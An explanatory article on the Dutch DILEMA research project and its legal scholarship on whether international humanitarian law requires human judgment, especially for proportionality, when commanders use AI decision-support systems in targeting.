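# The DILEMA project on human agency and human judgment under international humanitarian law

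## The law of targeting and the question DILEMA asked

DILEMA, short for Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence, was a Dutch research project on how armed forces can use artificial intelligence (AI) while people keep control over it. It ran from 2020 to 2024 at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. Much of its legal work concerned software that advises the people who choose targets. The relevant law is international humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, which governs how the parties to a conflict may fight.

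Suppose a commander has a few minutes to decide whether to bomb a warehouse where an enemy unit stores rockets. Apartment blocks stand on two sides of it. One program uses drone video, phone signals and satellite images to estimate that between four and nine civilians are within reach of the blast. Another program uses that estimate and the military value of the rockets to produce advice that the strike would be lawful. May the commander rely on the estimate? May the commander simply adopt the advice? Both questions raise the one that occupied DILEMA's lawyers, which is whether the law requires a person to weigh the civilian harm against the military value, or only requires that the attack turn out to be lawful.

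The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted in its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that some states have already computerised the estimate of incidental civilian casualties. Their commanders use the figure as one source of information when judging whether an attack would be lawful.

### Three duties

The commander's duties appear in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

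Distinction concerns what the target is. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians as such and attacks not aimed at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, the warehouse is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A warehouse full of rockets meets this test, but the same building probably fails it a week after the unit has moved out. If there is doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, the commander must presume that it is not in military use.

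Article 57 requires precautions, mainly from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it, which for the warehouse might mean a smaller bomb. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also give effective warning where circumstances permit, and call off or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be too great.

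The rule of proportionality can prohibit an attack even when the target has been verified and every feasible precaution taken. Article 51(5)(b) bans an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 repeats this test and requires planners to refrain from launching an attack that fails it.

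Because the rule uses the words "expected" and "anticipated", lawyers assess proportionality on the information reasonably available to the commander before the attack. If a family had entered the warehouse unseen, and no reasonable check would have revealed them, their deaths would not by themselves make the attack disproportionate. An attack also breaches the rule if the commander expected it to kill far too many people, even if the building turns out to be empty. The assessment therefore depends heavily on what the commander could have known, and in the scene the software supplies that information.

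In the ICRC's reading, humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful. A machine may perform technical tasks, but the people who use it must comply with the law. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute likewise start from the position that responsibility for a legal determination cannot pass to a machine, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025). They add that IHL, on a broadly shared view, permits commanders to rely on automated tools within limits. It is much less clear where those limits lie, and a commander can be fully responsible for a decision while having done almost none of the thinking behind it.

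The United States and Israel, whose software is discussed below, are outside the treaty. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. But the three duties are also customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

### Rules, standards and the reasonable commander

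Proportionality is a standard, like the duty to drive with reasonable care, rather than a rule, like a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A roadside camera can apply the speed limit, and two cameras will give the same reading. Applying the duty of care requires someone to look at the rain, the traffic and the children on the pavement, and then judge. The Protocol contains no ratio of civilian deaths to destroyed rockets, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one, because the two have no common unit. Henderson and Reece, in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, point out that the treaties leave the key terms undefined and that courts have done little to explain them.

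In the warehouse case, the answer could change even if the estimate stayed at four to nine civilians. If the unit is about to fire the rockets at a city, the advantage of destroying them tonight is large. If intelligence shows that the rockets lack fuses and will sit there for a month, the advantage is smaller, and a better opportunity may come. Two competent officers could also disagree on the same facts. Bohrer, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, treats such disagreement as common among reasonable commanders and reads the law as a deliberate choice of flexibility over uniform results.

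The standard of the "reasonable military commander" limits the discretion of the officer on the spot. This imagined commander has the training and experience that the job ordinarily brings, is reasonably well informed and makes sensible use of the information, much like the "reasonable person" in negligence law. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal used this standard in its 2000 report. A commander's sincere belief that the harm was acceptable is no defence if no reasonable commander could have shared it, but a commander whose decision fell within the range of reasonable views has not broken the law just because a critic would have decided otherwise.

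This matters for software because a rule is much easier to automate than a standard. A program could check whether a target lies within 200 metres of a hospital. It is harder to say whether a program can judge what is "excessive", or whether its output is different in kind from a judgment.

### What the software does

Most of the systems at issue use machine learning. In older decision software, programmers wrote the instructions, such as "if the vehicle has tracks and a turret, label it a tank". In machine learning, developers collect a large set of examples, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit them. The model thus captures a pattern from the data without anyone writing it down. It then applies the pattern to new cases and typically returns a score or a probability, such as an 87 per cent chance that a shape in a video frame is a truck.

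A model built this way tends to do well on new cases that resemble its training examples and badly on others. This makes war a poor setting for it. The ICRC notes that good data from armed conflicts are hard to get, that adversaries practise deception, and that training data can lose their value soon after fighting starts, since each side tries to surprise the other. Users may also be unable to tell how a more complex model reached its output.

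Militaries can put such a model into a weapon or a decision-support system. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A decision-support system uses no force. Blanchard and Bruun divide its possible functions into describing (flagging relevant information), predicting (such as forecasting troop movements) and recommending (nominating a target or a course of action). In the warehouse scene, the program that counts civilians is an information system, since it supplies a fact or an estimate that someone uses to make a decision. The program that labels the strike lawful is a recommendation system because it proposes the decision.

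If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian car for a military one, it may attack at once. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nobody dies unless a person believes the output and acts on it. How well this safeguard works depends on the person. People under pressure tend to trust a machine's output even when other information suggests it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. The ICRC warns that an officer who attacks on the basis of the output alone becomes a "human rubber stamp". At that point, Blanchard and Bruun observe, the decision-support system is effectively an autonomous weapon. A single system can also be designed to work both ways. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself.

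Autonomous weapons have nevertheless taken most of the legal attention, and states have debated them for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, described the session of 16–20 November 2026 as a discussion of what could form the basis of a future instrument. The Science Diplomat reported that month that governments had agreed to start developing rules but had not decided whether the rules would be binding. Decision-support software has no comparable process of its own. It is less dramatic than an autonomous weapon, and a human formally remains in charge. It also fits less easily into existing procedures. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges states to review the legality of every new weapon, means or method of warfare, which plainly covers an autonomous weapon. Whether it covers analytical software is less settled,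 although the ICRC argues that it does when the software influences how forces use their weapons.

Taylor Woodcock, then a doctoral researcher on the DILEMA project, said in an interview with the Asser Institute (2023) that the Geneva debate had distracted from problems that might prove more urgent, because militaries can adopt software far more easily than autonomous weapons and with far less scrutiny. Later events have supported this view. These problems are now receiving somewhat more attention. In October 2026 the ICRC published a separate set of *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on decision-support systems in armed conflict.

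The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. It combines intelligence feeds for commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury in the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. This average gives some idea of how many legal judgments such a campaign requires, but not of how long anyone spent on a given target, because many staffs work in parallel.

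An earlier case more closely resembles the warehouse. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. The software had only detected a vehicle. The commander decided to attack, based on an understanding of the scene that the software had helped to shape.

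Israel's Habsora ("Gospel") system is closer to a recommendation system. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it reportedly uses aggregated intelligence to propose targets in Gaza. A human operator still has to authorise each strike, but the reported workflow keeps the step from proposal to attack as short as possible.

### The project

DILEMA ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 December 2024, with funding from the Dutch Research Council's programme for responsible innovation. Bérénice Boutin, a scholar of international law at the Asser Institute, led it. The institute's *Project Team* page lists an unusual mix for a legal project, with specialists in international and military law working alongside Sadjad Soltanzadeh, a philosopher of technology, and Tomasz Żurek, a computer scientist.

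According to the Asser Institute's *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)* page, the team would first examine why human control over military technology matters, then identify the functions in which people must keep a role, and finally study how engineers could build those limits into the technology. The project's stated aim was to ensure that tools meant to assist a decision do not "in reality" replace critical human judgment. The words "in reality" are important because a person formally decides in every system described above.

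Publications have continued since the funding ended. Klaudia Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), treats military AI as a continuing experiment in which people also shape legal norms as they modify and retrain models. The open-access volume *Legal, Ethical, and Technical Dilemmas in Military Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Boutin, Woodcock and Soltanzadeh, appeared in April 2026 and covers topics from autonomous weapons to technology that augments soldiers' abilities.

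Woodcock argues that a commander's proportionality assessment requires legal reasoning that only people can do. Boutin and Woodcock have also set out what meaningful human control would require of a system's design. Other lawyers reply that IHL requires an analysis and a lawful result, but does not require a human to perform the analysis.

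## Woodcock's argument that proportionality needs human legal reasoning

Woodcock (2023) starts from the proportionality standard rather than from a general IHL requirement of human judgment in targeting. States disagree about whether such a general requirement exists, and Woodcock calls it abstract and unsettled. The article, *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard*, which came out in print in the journal *Global Society* in January 2024, examines what kind of reasoning proportionality requires of a commander and whether a commander who uses machine-learning software can still do it.

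Woodcock concludes that a system that recommends a verdict on proportionality would be unfit for the job. Woodcock objects less strongly to systems that supply facts and estimates, but concludes that commanders should treat them with caution because they may distort the commander's reasoning.

### Law as a practice

Woodcock draws on scholars who see international law as a set of social practices as well as a body of rules. They use "practice" to mean a pattern of action that has meaning for the people who take part in it. Legal reasoning is a practice in which someone interprets a norm, applies it to the facts and makes a claim, which others accept or reject by shared standards of valid argument. Judges reason this way after the event, as do commanders and their legal advisers beforehand, when they ask whether a planned strike would be lawful.

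Woodcock treats human agency as part of this practice too. People exercise it by taking part in the reasoning, to a greater or lesser degree, whereas philosophers often explain agency through something inside a person, such as intention or free will. Woodcock's account suits targeting, where analysts, lawyers and commanders all contribute and the judgment is hard to locate in any one person's mind. It also means that an officer's signature at the end of the process is weak evidence of human agency, which depends on how much of the reasoning the people in the chain still did.

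Woodcock argues that it matters legally who does the reasoning because IHL regulates more than effects. IHL is meant to limit harm to civilians partly through open standards, and an open standard requires a certain quality of decision. In the interview with the Asser Institute, Woodcock likewise said that the law regulates the process of deciding as well as the effects of force. Much of the argument depends on this premise, because a lawyer who thinks that proportionality only forbids excessive attacks could agree with everything Woodcock writes about machine learning and still see no legal problem.

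### Recommendation systems

In the article, Woodcock considers a hypothetical recommendation system that would predict how likely a proposed attack is to be proportionate, and assumes, "without conceding", that engineers could build it. The objection concerns the nature of the system's output, so it would apply even if the system worked as designed. Woodcock argues that a proportionality decision, unlike a statistical prediction, is contextual, qualitative and value-laden.

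A machine-learning model scores a new case by how well it fits correlations in the training data, so the score never depends purely on the context of that case. A constructed example shows why this could matter. An army plans to destroy a road bridge and expects six civilians to die. An enemy armoured brigade will cross the bridge tonight to attack a besieged town and has no other crossing within reach. A reasonable commander could well accept the six deaths. A month later, the army considers a strike on a similar bridge, again with six expected deaths. This time the enemy has three pontoon bridges nearby, and the strike would delay a few supply trucks by an hour. The bridge may still be a military objective, but six deaths now look excessive. A model given only the target type, the weapon and the expected deaths will return the same score for both strikes.

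Woodcock thinks that more data would not be enough, and anticipates the reply that a developer could add a field for alternative crossings, which might let the model tell the two bridges apart. To know which facts are relevant, a person needs a background understanding of the conflict and of the military's aims and limits. The next case may depend on something that nobody thought to record, such as the army's own need for the bridge on Thursday. A model can also pick up a correlation that has no legal bearing, whereas a person can ask whether a factor is causally relevant. Woodcock's argument about context probably depends more on the state of the technology than the arguments about the other two features do, because it depends on how much of a situation a system can take in.

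Proportionality is qualitative because civilian lives and military advantage share no unit, so a model has no quantity of "excess" to detect. Woodcock relies here on the standard of the reasonable military commander and calls it "intersubjective", meaning that it is more than one officer's opinion but not an external measure. Commanders acquire a shared sense of what is reasonable through training, experience and military culture, and they keep adjusting its bounds as they decide new cases. A model trained on enough of their decisions would at best predict what commanders tend to decide. A commander might find that prediction useful, but someone would still have to decide whether the civilian deaths in a particular attack are excessive for the military advantage.

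The word "value-laden" refers to the worth of human life. Woodcock argues that nobody can apply the legal test without valuing the lives at stake, but does not say that commanders should decide by morality alone or subscribe to any particular ethical theory. In support, Woodcock cites the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899 and recurs in modern treaties. Under the clause, people in cases the treaties do not cover remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

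Lawyers have long disagreed about the legal effect of this clause. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called it an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but would not find the weapons illegal based on the clause alone. Woodcock also uses the clause modestly, as an aid to interpreting other norms and as support for reading "excessive" with a moral concern for life in mind.

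Woodcock adds that humans can value life because they are sentient and mortal, and quotes Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, as saying that machines "lack morality and mortality". This argument goes beyond the Martens Clause, which may show that the value of life belongs in the proportionality test but not that only a mortal being can give useful advice on it. This part of the argument is philosophical, and a reader can accept the legal interpretation without it.

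Woodcock concludes that recommendation systems are "not fit for purpose", but does not say that a commander who consults one breaks the law. Woodcock worries that a commander who relies on the system's score has replaced the required reasoning with something else. It is harder to object to an officer who does the full weighing before looking at the score. That officer has already done the reasoning, so any objection would have to rest on the risk that the score sways the officer afterwards.

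It is also a little unclear whether Woodcock means the conclusion to be permanent. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), a summary of the article, reports Woodcock's conclusion that the systems "currently" lack the capacity for such judgments. Woodcock's closing remarks also refer to the current state of the art. But the article makes a firmer moral claim, that an algorithmic copy of the assessment "can only ever" be an abstraction of it.

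### Information systems

Armies already use programs that estimate collateral damage, and machine learning could extend them. Woodcock does not object to such systems in principle, since a commander still has to weigh the estimate. But the commander's judgment then rests partly on the software's output, which may be unreliable, biased or impossible to check.

Unreliability comes mainly from the unfamiliar cases that keep arising in war, and Woodcock doubts that militaries would have the resources to collect and label examples of them all. Opponents can also attack the model directly. Woodcock cites an experiment in which researchers 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle. Similar manipulation could cause a model to miscount civilians.

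Woodcock distinguishes several sources of bias. Historical bias is human prejudice already present in the records used to train a model. Data-set bias enters when people label the examples. Statistical bias arises when the algorithm compresses the data, which can amplify the other two. Users add automation bias and other failings. They may look only for information that confirms the system's output, or gradually lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. If everyone around them regards the system as objective, they find it even harder to challenge.

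Opacity makes all of this hard to detect. The law requires a commander to gather and consider the information reasonably available. If nobody can say why the system reported four civilians and not eight, the commander has little basis for deciding how much weight to give the figure. The reason for the figure may also fall outside what is "reasonably available", in which case the legal test would not clearly require the commander to have it.

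Woodcock illustrates these problems with "signature" strikes, in which forces picked targets by supposedly suspicious patterns of behaviour. A signature might be no more than a man of a certain age carrying a weapon in a certain area, with no other link to the fighting. Woodcock considers this practice legally dubious even without AI. Suppose that records shaped by it end up in the training data of the program that counts civilians around the rocket warehouse. Nine civilians are near the building, including four armed men guarding their shops. The program classes these four as probable fighters and reports five civilians. The commander weighs five deaths against the rockets, carefully and in good faith, but cannot see that the program has left four civilians out of its count.

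Woodcock argues that to guard against this, commanders need at least a basic understanding of how the system works, an explanation of why it produced the particular output, and a justification of how they used it. They do not need a complete technical explanation. Investigators and courts will also need the commander's justification if they later examine the strike. If machine learning is as opaque as Woodcock describes, many systems could not provide an explanation of a particular output, and a commander who took the requirement seriously could not use them.

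The warehouse count also makes the distinction between information and recommendation somewhat harder to maintain. Woodcock observes that selecting information is itself a contextual and social judgment, of a kind that machine learning cannot make. Taken literally, this objection would apply to many information systems as well as to recommendation systems. The distinction seems to hold better as a matter of degree. Counting people involves almost no legal judgment. Counting civilians involves a legal classification, because someone or something has to decide who is a civilian, and a verdict of "not excessive" is the whole legal decision.

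### The thesis: when errors become reasonable

Woodcock returned to the subject in a doctoral thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, defended on 25 March 2026. The University of Amsterdam has embargoed the full text until March 2028, but the abstract and an interview set out the main claims. Woodcock asked in the article whether software displaces legal reasoning, and in the thesis also asks whether it changes the law. If legal terms get their meaning from everyday interpretation, a tool that alters that interpretation can alter the meaning of "civilian" or "excessive" without any state amending a treaty.

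According to the abstract, practitioners may well keep the power to decide, while the system shapes the "choice architectures" in which they do so, meaning how their options are presented to them. Woodcock identifies three changes, the first of which is in how practitioners understand the facts. Armies collect more drone footage and intelligence than people can process, so they use software to sift it, and the software may rely on the wrong features. In the interview with the University of Amsterdam, Woodcock described a classifier that was very good at telling wolves from dogs in photographs. People discovered that it was relying on the snow in the background, but often they cannot find out which features a system is using.

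Another change is that standards that were meant to be qualitative become partly numerical. The last is that statistics can gradually reshape legal categories. Woodcock said that when a system continually classifies people, its users may come to interpret "civilian" and "soldier" in new ways. Some of this begins long before deployment. In a September 2025 conference talk, summarised by the Asser Institute (2025), Woodcock pointed out that developers decide how to label objects and people in the data, and that these labels can later influence whom a user treats as a member of a militant group. Companies that build military AI therefore take part in interpreting the law.

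Woodcock argues in the interview that each error made with a machine-learning system may count as a reasonable mistake. A commander who hits the wrong target has not necessarily broken the law if the decision was reasonable on the information available. A machine-learning system has a margin of error, but because it is opaque, the commander cannot foresee which outputs will be wrong. For example, a hypothetical system that wrongly marks 3 in every 100 people as fighters would wrongly mark 30 people out of 1,000. If forces attacked those 30 people, the commanders may have acted reasonably in every case, even though the total was predictable.

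The article had already raised this possibility, citing *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) and *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022). Bruun and colleagues also note that IHL sets no express level of reliability for weapon systems, such as a maximum failure rate. IHL therefore has no express threshold for deciding whether 30 errors in 1,000 are too many.

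The law partly addresses this problem. A known error rate is part of the information available to the commander, and the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to each of the 1,000 people. A commander who knows that 3 in 100 are wrong and checks nobody would have trouble calling the result reasonable. The danger is greater where the commander does not know the error rate, or knows only a figure that understates it. Woodcock stresses that accuracy figures describe performance in tests and are a poor guide to performance in a messy war, and calls for checks that make commanders aware of a system's risks. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, sees a related shift in attacks that affect civilian infrastructure, where decision-support systems leave the legal rules unchanged but significantly change how militaries work out which harm is foreseeable.

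Woodcock's practical advice in the interview is to preserve "space to hesitate". A commander needs time to bring knowledge, experience, intuition and values to a decision about people's lives, and fast systems tend to take that time away. Hesitation is hard to measure, and a slow decision can be a bad one. But militaries can still apply the advice by checking whether an officer had a real opportunity to doubt a system's output before acting on it.

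### Dorsey on numbers and precautions

Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, takes up Woodcock's idea of choice architectures in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2025). She traces a habit of turning legal and moral judgments into numbers back to the Vietnam War, when the American military used a Hamlet Evaluation System to score how far it had "pacified" the countryside. The scores looked rigorous but depended on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports. Later examples include software for estimating collateral damage, such as a tool nicknamed "Bugsplat".

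Dorsey's main example, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, does not depend on AI. It is the number of expected civilian deaths that a commander may accept in a strike before asking a superior for approval. It was meant to determine who decides, not what is lawful. Dorsey argues that it nevertheless works as an anchor, a first number that pulls later judgments towards it. If the cut-off is ten, nine deaths can start to seem acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018, but Dorsey sees their influence in allied practice. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), an earlier policy paper by Dorsey, cites an operator who told *+972 Magazine* that Israeli forces in Gaza could accept 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a Hamas fighter without special permission.

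This history complicates Woodcock's contrast between statistical software and commanders who reason qualitatively. Dorsey shows that commanders were using thresholds and casualty tables well before machine learning arrived, so removing AI would not remove numerical methods from their decisions. The history also raises an awkward question for anyone who locates law in practice, because the long use of cut-off values could be said to have made them part of the law. Dorsey would presumably reply that the treaty still requires a case-by-case assessment, and that a military's bad habits do not change its obligations.

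Dorsey also shifts attention from proportionality to precautions. On this reading of the Protocol, proportionality is a final safeguard that applies once a commander has taken every feasible precaution and still expects some civilians to die, although planners must keep revisiting both duties as circumstances change. A cut-off value or a casualty estimate can upset this order. If the software predicts nine deaths at the warehouse and the limit is ten, the staff may approve the strike without asking whether a smaller bomb, or a strike at three in the morning, would reduce the deaths to two. Such an attack could breach the duty of precautions even if nine deaths would not have been excessive. Dorsey also warns, drawing on Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), that long machine-generated target lists can put staff under so much time pressure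 that they skip verification altogether.

The evidence for some of these effects is weaker than the argument might suggest. Dorsey's claim that commanders will lose their skills relies partly on a medical study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. Something similar could plausibly happen to targeting staff, but they work in a very different setting.

Dorsey recommends that militaries build fixed points into the targeting process where people stop and make the legal decision, and that they train commanders by comparing past cases instead of teaching them numerical thresholds. They should also measure civilian harm after a strike in the same terms they used to estimate it beforehand. Otherwise a program that reports five civilians where there were nine could keep making the same mistake.

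## Boutin and Woodcock on meaningful human control and lawful design

Boutin and Woodcock argue that human control should begin while a program is being developed. If developers build in a mistake that makes the program undercount civilians, a commander can do little about it months later. They base their argument on "meaningful human control", a term that nearly everyone in the debate on autonomous weapons supports, though few people define it the same way.

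### A phrase without agreed content

The campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the Protocol's provision on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in a 2013 paper on British policy. By 2014 other organisations and some states had adopted it. Jonathan Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, notes that both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons could accept it. The phrase committed them to very little, because Article 36 deliberately left open what would make control meaningful. Richard Moyes, of the group, called it "a space for discussion and negotiation".

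One open question was what people are supposed to control. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control*, point out that Article 36 used the phrase to mean control over individual attacks, while others used it differently. An army might meet a requirement to control the technology by testing a program that counts civilians and training the staff who use it, but a requirement to control each attack would also mean that someone has to exercise control over a particular strike, such as one on a rocket warehouse.

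Critics consider the phrase "meaningful human control" too vague for law. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, notes that some already regard the principle as binding customary law, despite no consensus on what it requires. *Filling the Empty Box*, a reflection for the European Society of International Law, calls the requirement "little more than an empty box" and then proposes some content for it.

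IHL's existing reliance on open terms such as "excessive" only partly justifies leaving "meaningful human control" open too. "Excessive" appears in a treaty, and military lawyers have decades of practice in applying it, however much they disagree. It would be better to give "meaningful human control" some legal content, as Boutin and Woodcock try to do.

### Control in the service of existing law

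In *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, a chapter that first appeared as a working paper in May 2022, Boutin and Woodcock (2024) agree that meaningful human control is an indeterminate notion and hard to put into practice. They want to clarify it so that it can support existing international law. In their introduction to the handbook containing the chapter, the editors Geiß and Lahmann (2024) explain that Boutin and Woodcock ask what kind of control the law requires. On this approach, a control measure is worth having if it helps people meet their legal obligations.

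That makes the phrase more useful to lawyers. But if control means whatever compliance with IHL requires, they can't use the phrase to settle whether IHL requires a person to weigh the civilian deaths against the rockets. The answer depends on Woodcock's separate argument about proportionality.

Boutin and Woodcock also relate control to human agency and responsibility. If agency is the part people play in a shared practice, as Woodcock holds, it would be a mistake to look for control only in the officer at the screen. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* similarly describes agency as distributed between people and AI and emerging from their interaction. In the warehouse case, the developer who decided how to label armed men in the training data and the officer who approves the strike both influence it. The danger is that so many people have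 a small share in the decision that none of them feels responsible for it.

The chapter covers military AI in general because autonomous weapons are only a small part of it. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022), Boutin points out that data from a system meant only for surveillance may later enter a targeting process. In the US Army's Project Convergence, drones send reconnaissance data to algorithms that update maps, rank possible targets, match threats to weapons and pass targeting information to the systems that control fire. A rule about autonomous weapons might cover almost none of this if a person still gives formal approval at the end.

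Boutin and Woodcock therefore put more emphasis on the stages before deployment. Their approach, which they call compliance by design, builds legal requirements into a system and its procedures before anyone uses it in a conflict. Geiß and Lahmann describe it as one feasible way to achieve control "by and through human operators", so the operator is still needed. According to an article in Just Security, if legal advisers are absent at the beginning, engineers end up making important decisions about IHL through their technical choices.

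### Boutin on the responsibility of states

Boutin's 2022 article examines state responsibility in more detail. A state is internationally responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Unlike prosecuting an individual for a war crime, establishing state responsibility generally does not require proof of intent or fault.

Boutin argues that a state can act only through human beings, and that attribution therefore requires first identifying something a person did or failed to do that contributed to the breach. An operator who formally supervises a system but cannot really influence the outcome may not have supplied that conduct. Boutin is responding to some lawyers who think AI changes nothing about attribution, because soldiers are organs of the state and the state answers for what they do on duty, whatever software they use.

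Where to look for it depends on how people use the system. If a soldier uses object recognition as a visual aid while also watching the scene directly, the soldier's own actions are a sufficient basis. An air-defence system in automatic mode gives its operator very little time or information to stop an attack, so Boutin looks to the people who decided to activate it and set its limits. Decision-support systems are harder to place. An officer may really assess a recommendation, or may approve it without enough time for anyone to assess it. In the second case, Boutin finds a stronger basis in the decision to adopt and deploy the system.

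Boutin concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" for states, although the relevant conduct may be that of decision-makers rather than operators. It is debatable whether an uninformed approval is no conduct at all, because an officer who authorises a strike has done something, even if they understood very little. But the state would be responsible on either view, and Boutin's view directs attention to people who had time to ask whether the system worked.

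A state can also breach its obligations before anyone is hurt. Boutin relies on the duty to respect and ensure respect for IHL in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, on the weapons review in Article 36 of the Protocol, and on human rights law. In Boutin's view, these together require states to design and train algorithms in line with IHL and to reject systems that cannot comply. A state that buys its software has to seek information from the supplier and test the product, and commercial secrecy or technical complexity does not excuse it from doing so.

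This partly addresses Woodcock's worry about errors that each look reasonable. Even if every commander acted reasonably, the state could have breached its duty by adopting a program without checking how often it was wrong. The argument is weaker if the state measured the error rate and decided it was acceptable, since IHL sets no maximum. Boutin raises the possibility of strict liability, under which a state would be liable for harm from a hazardous activity even if it had taken care, but states would have to adopt new rules to establish this.

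### Kwik's five elements

Kwik focuses on the commander who decides to deploy an autonomous weapon. Kwik collected statements on meaningful human control made between 2013 and 2021 by states, international bodies, campaign groups and scholars, and found five recurring elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability.

They can be adapted to the program that counts civilians. Awareness means that the commander understands the program, knows the area around the warehouse and can foresee how the program will perform there, for instance that it misses people under market awnings. Weaponeering is the choice of means, including whether to reject a system, so the commander decides whether to use the program for this target at all. Context control limits how the program is used. The commander might rely on it only in daylight, or only for the open yard and not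 for the apartment blocks.

Kwik's main addition to earlier lists is the order. Awareness informs the choice of system and the limits on it, and awareness and limits together make the results more predictable. If something goes wrong, investigators can then ask what the commander knew and chose, which makes accountability easier to establish. A commander who understands a system poorly can also partly compensate by restricting it more tightly.

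The framework covers only the operational phase, but it depends heavily on work done during development. A commander cannot adjust a setting that the developers never provided, and any technique for explaining a model's output must be built into the design. Kwik and the DILEMA chapter therefore complement each other fairly well. A weakness of Kwik's method is that it gives every statement equal weight, whatever its source. The five elements show what participants in the debate have asked for, and Kwik accepts that lawyers still need to work out how much of each element IHL requires.

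### Turning law into a specification

Compliance by design requires someone to translate legal norms into instructions that engineers can use. Boutin concedes that distinction and proportionality "may not be reducible to code". If developers find that a system cannot comply, they must stop the project or redesign it so that people are sufficiently involved. The right design may therefore leave the proportionality decision to the commander.

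The project's technical researchers went further towards automation. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into Military Autonomous Devices* (2022), Kwik, Żurek and Tom van Engers describe a hypothetical targeting system designed around IHL from the start, and set out the legal tests and variables it would need. The system combines data-driven and knowledge-driven methods. In a hybrid of this kind, a learned component might estimate how many people are near the warehouse, while explicit rules written by people apply the legal tests. A lawyer can read such rules, which is an advantage over a single opaque model, but the rules depend on the estimate and cannot correct it if it is wrong.

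Woodcock also co-wrote a computational model of proportionality in 2022, a year before publishing the argument that systems recommending a proportionality verdict are unfit for purpose. The model and the argument are compatible if the model only sets out which facts an assessment needs and how they relate to each other, without assigning a value to a civilian life or a destroyed rocket. A legal adviser could then use it as a reminder to ask, for example, whether the unit has other rockets nearby. They conflict if the model also contains a threshold and its users treat the result as the verdict, because whoever set the threshold has then made much of the legal decision in advance, without having seen the attack.

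Woodcock's objections do not all apply equally to such a model. Explicit rules avoid machine learning's opacity and reliance on accidental correlations, but they do not remove the need to decide what "excessive" means in a particular case.

Klonowska's research raises a more practical difficulty. Klonowska interviewed military practitioners and found that integrating AI into operations is slow, complex and experimental, despite AI's reputation for speeding everything up. Developers keep retraining these models, so a system may behave differently a few months after passing its legal review. This makes it hard to treat compliance by design as a process that ends when engineers finish the system and lawyers approve it. Klonowska also argues that the promise of gradual improvement can hide shortcomings that no adjustment will remove. Boutin does call for continued monitoring as well as initial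 testing, and the project returned to the subject in a 2026 chapter on iterative assessment.

The efforts Klonowska examines include encoding the legal notion of reasonableness and using confidence scores to increase users' trust. A confidence score is a number attached to an output, such as 90 per cent for "military truck". That score is informative only if about 90 in every 100 outputs that receive it are correct, in the actual conflict as well as in testing. Increasing users' trust may also work against the commander's need to doubt the system. In Klonowska's account, such fixes can make uncertainty seem normal, though they are meant to reduce it.

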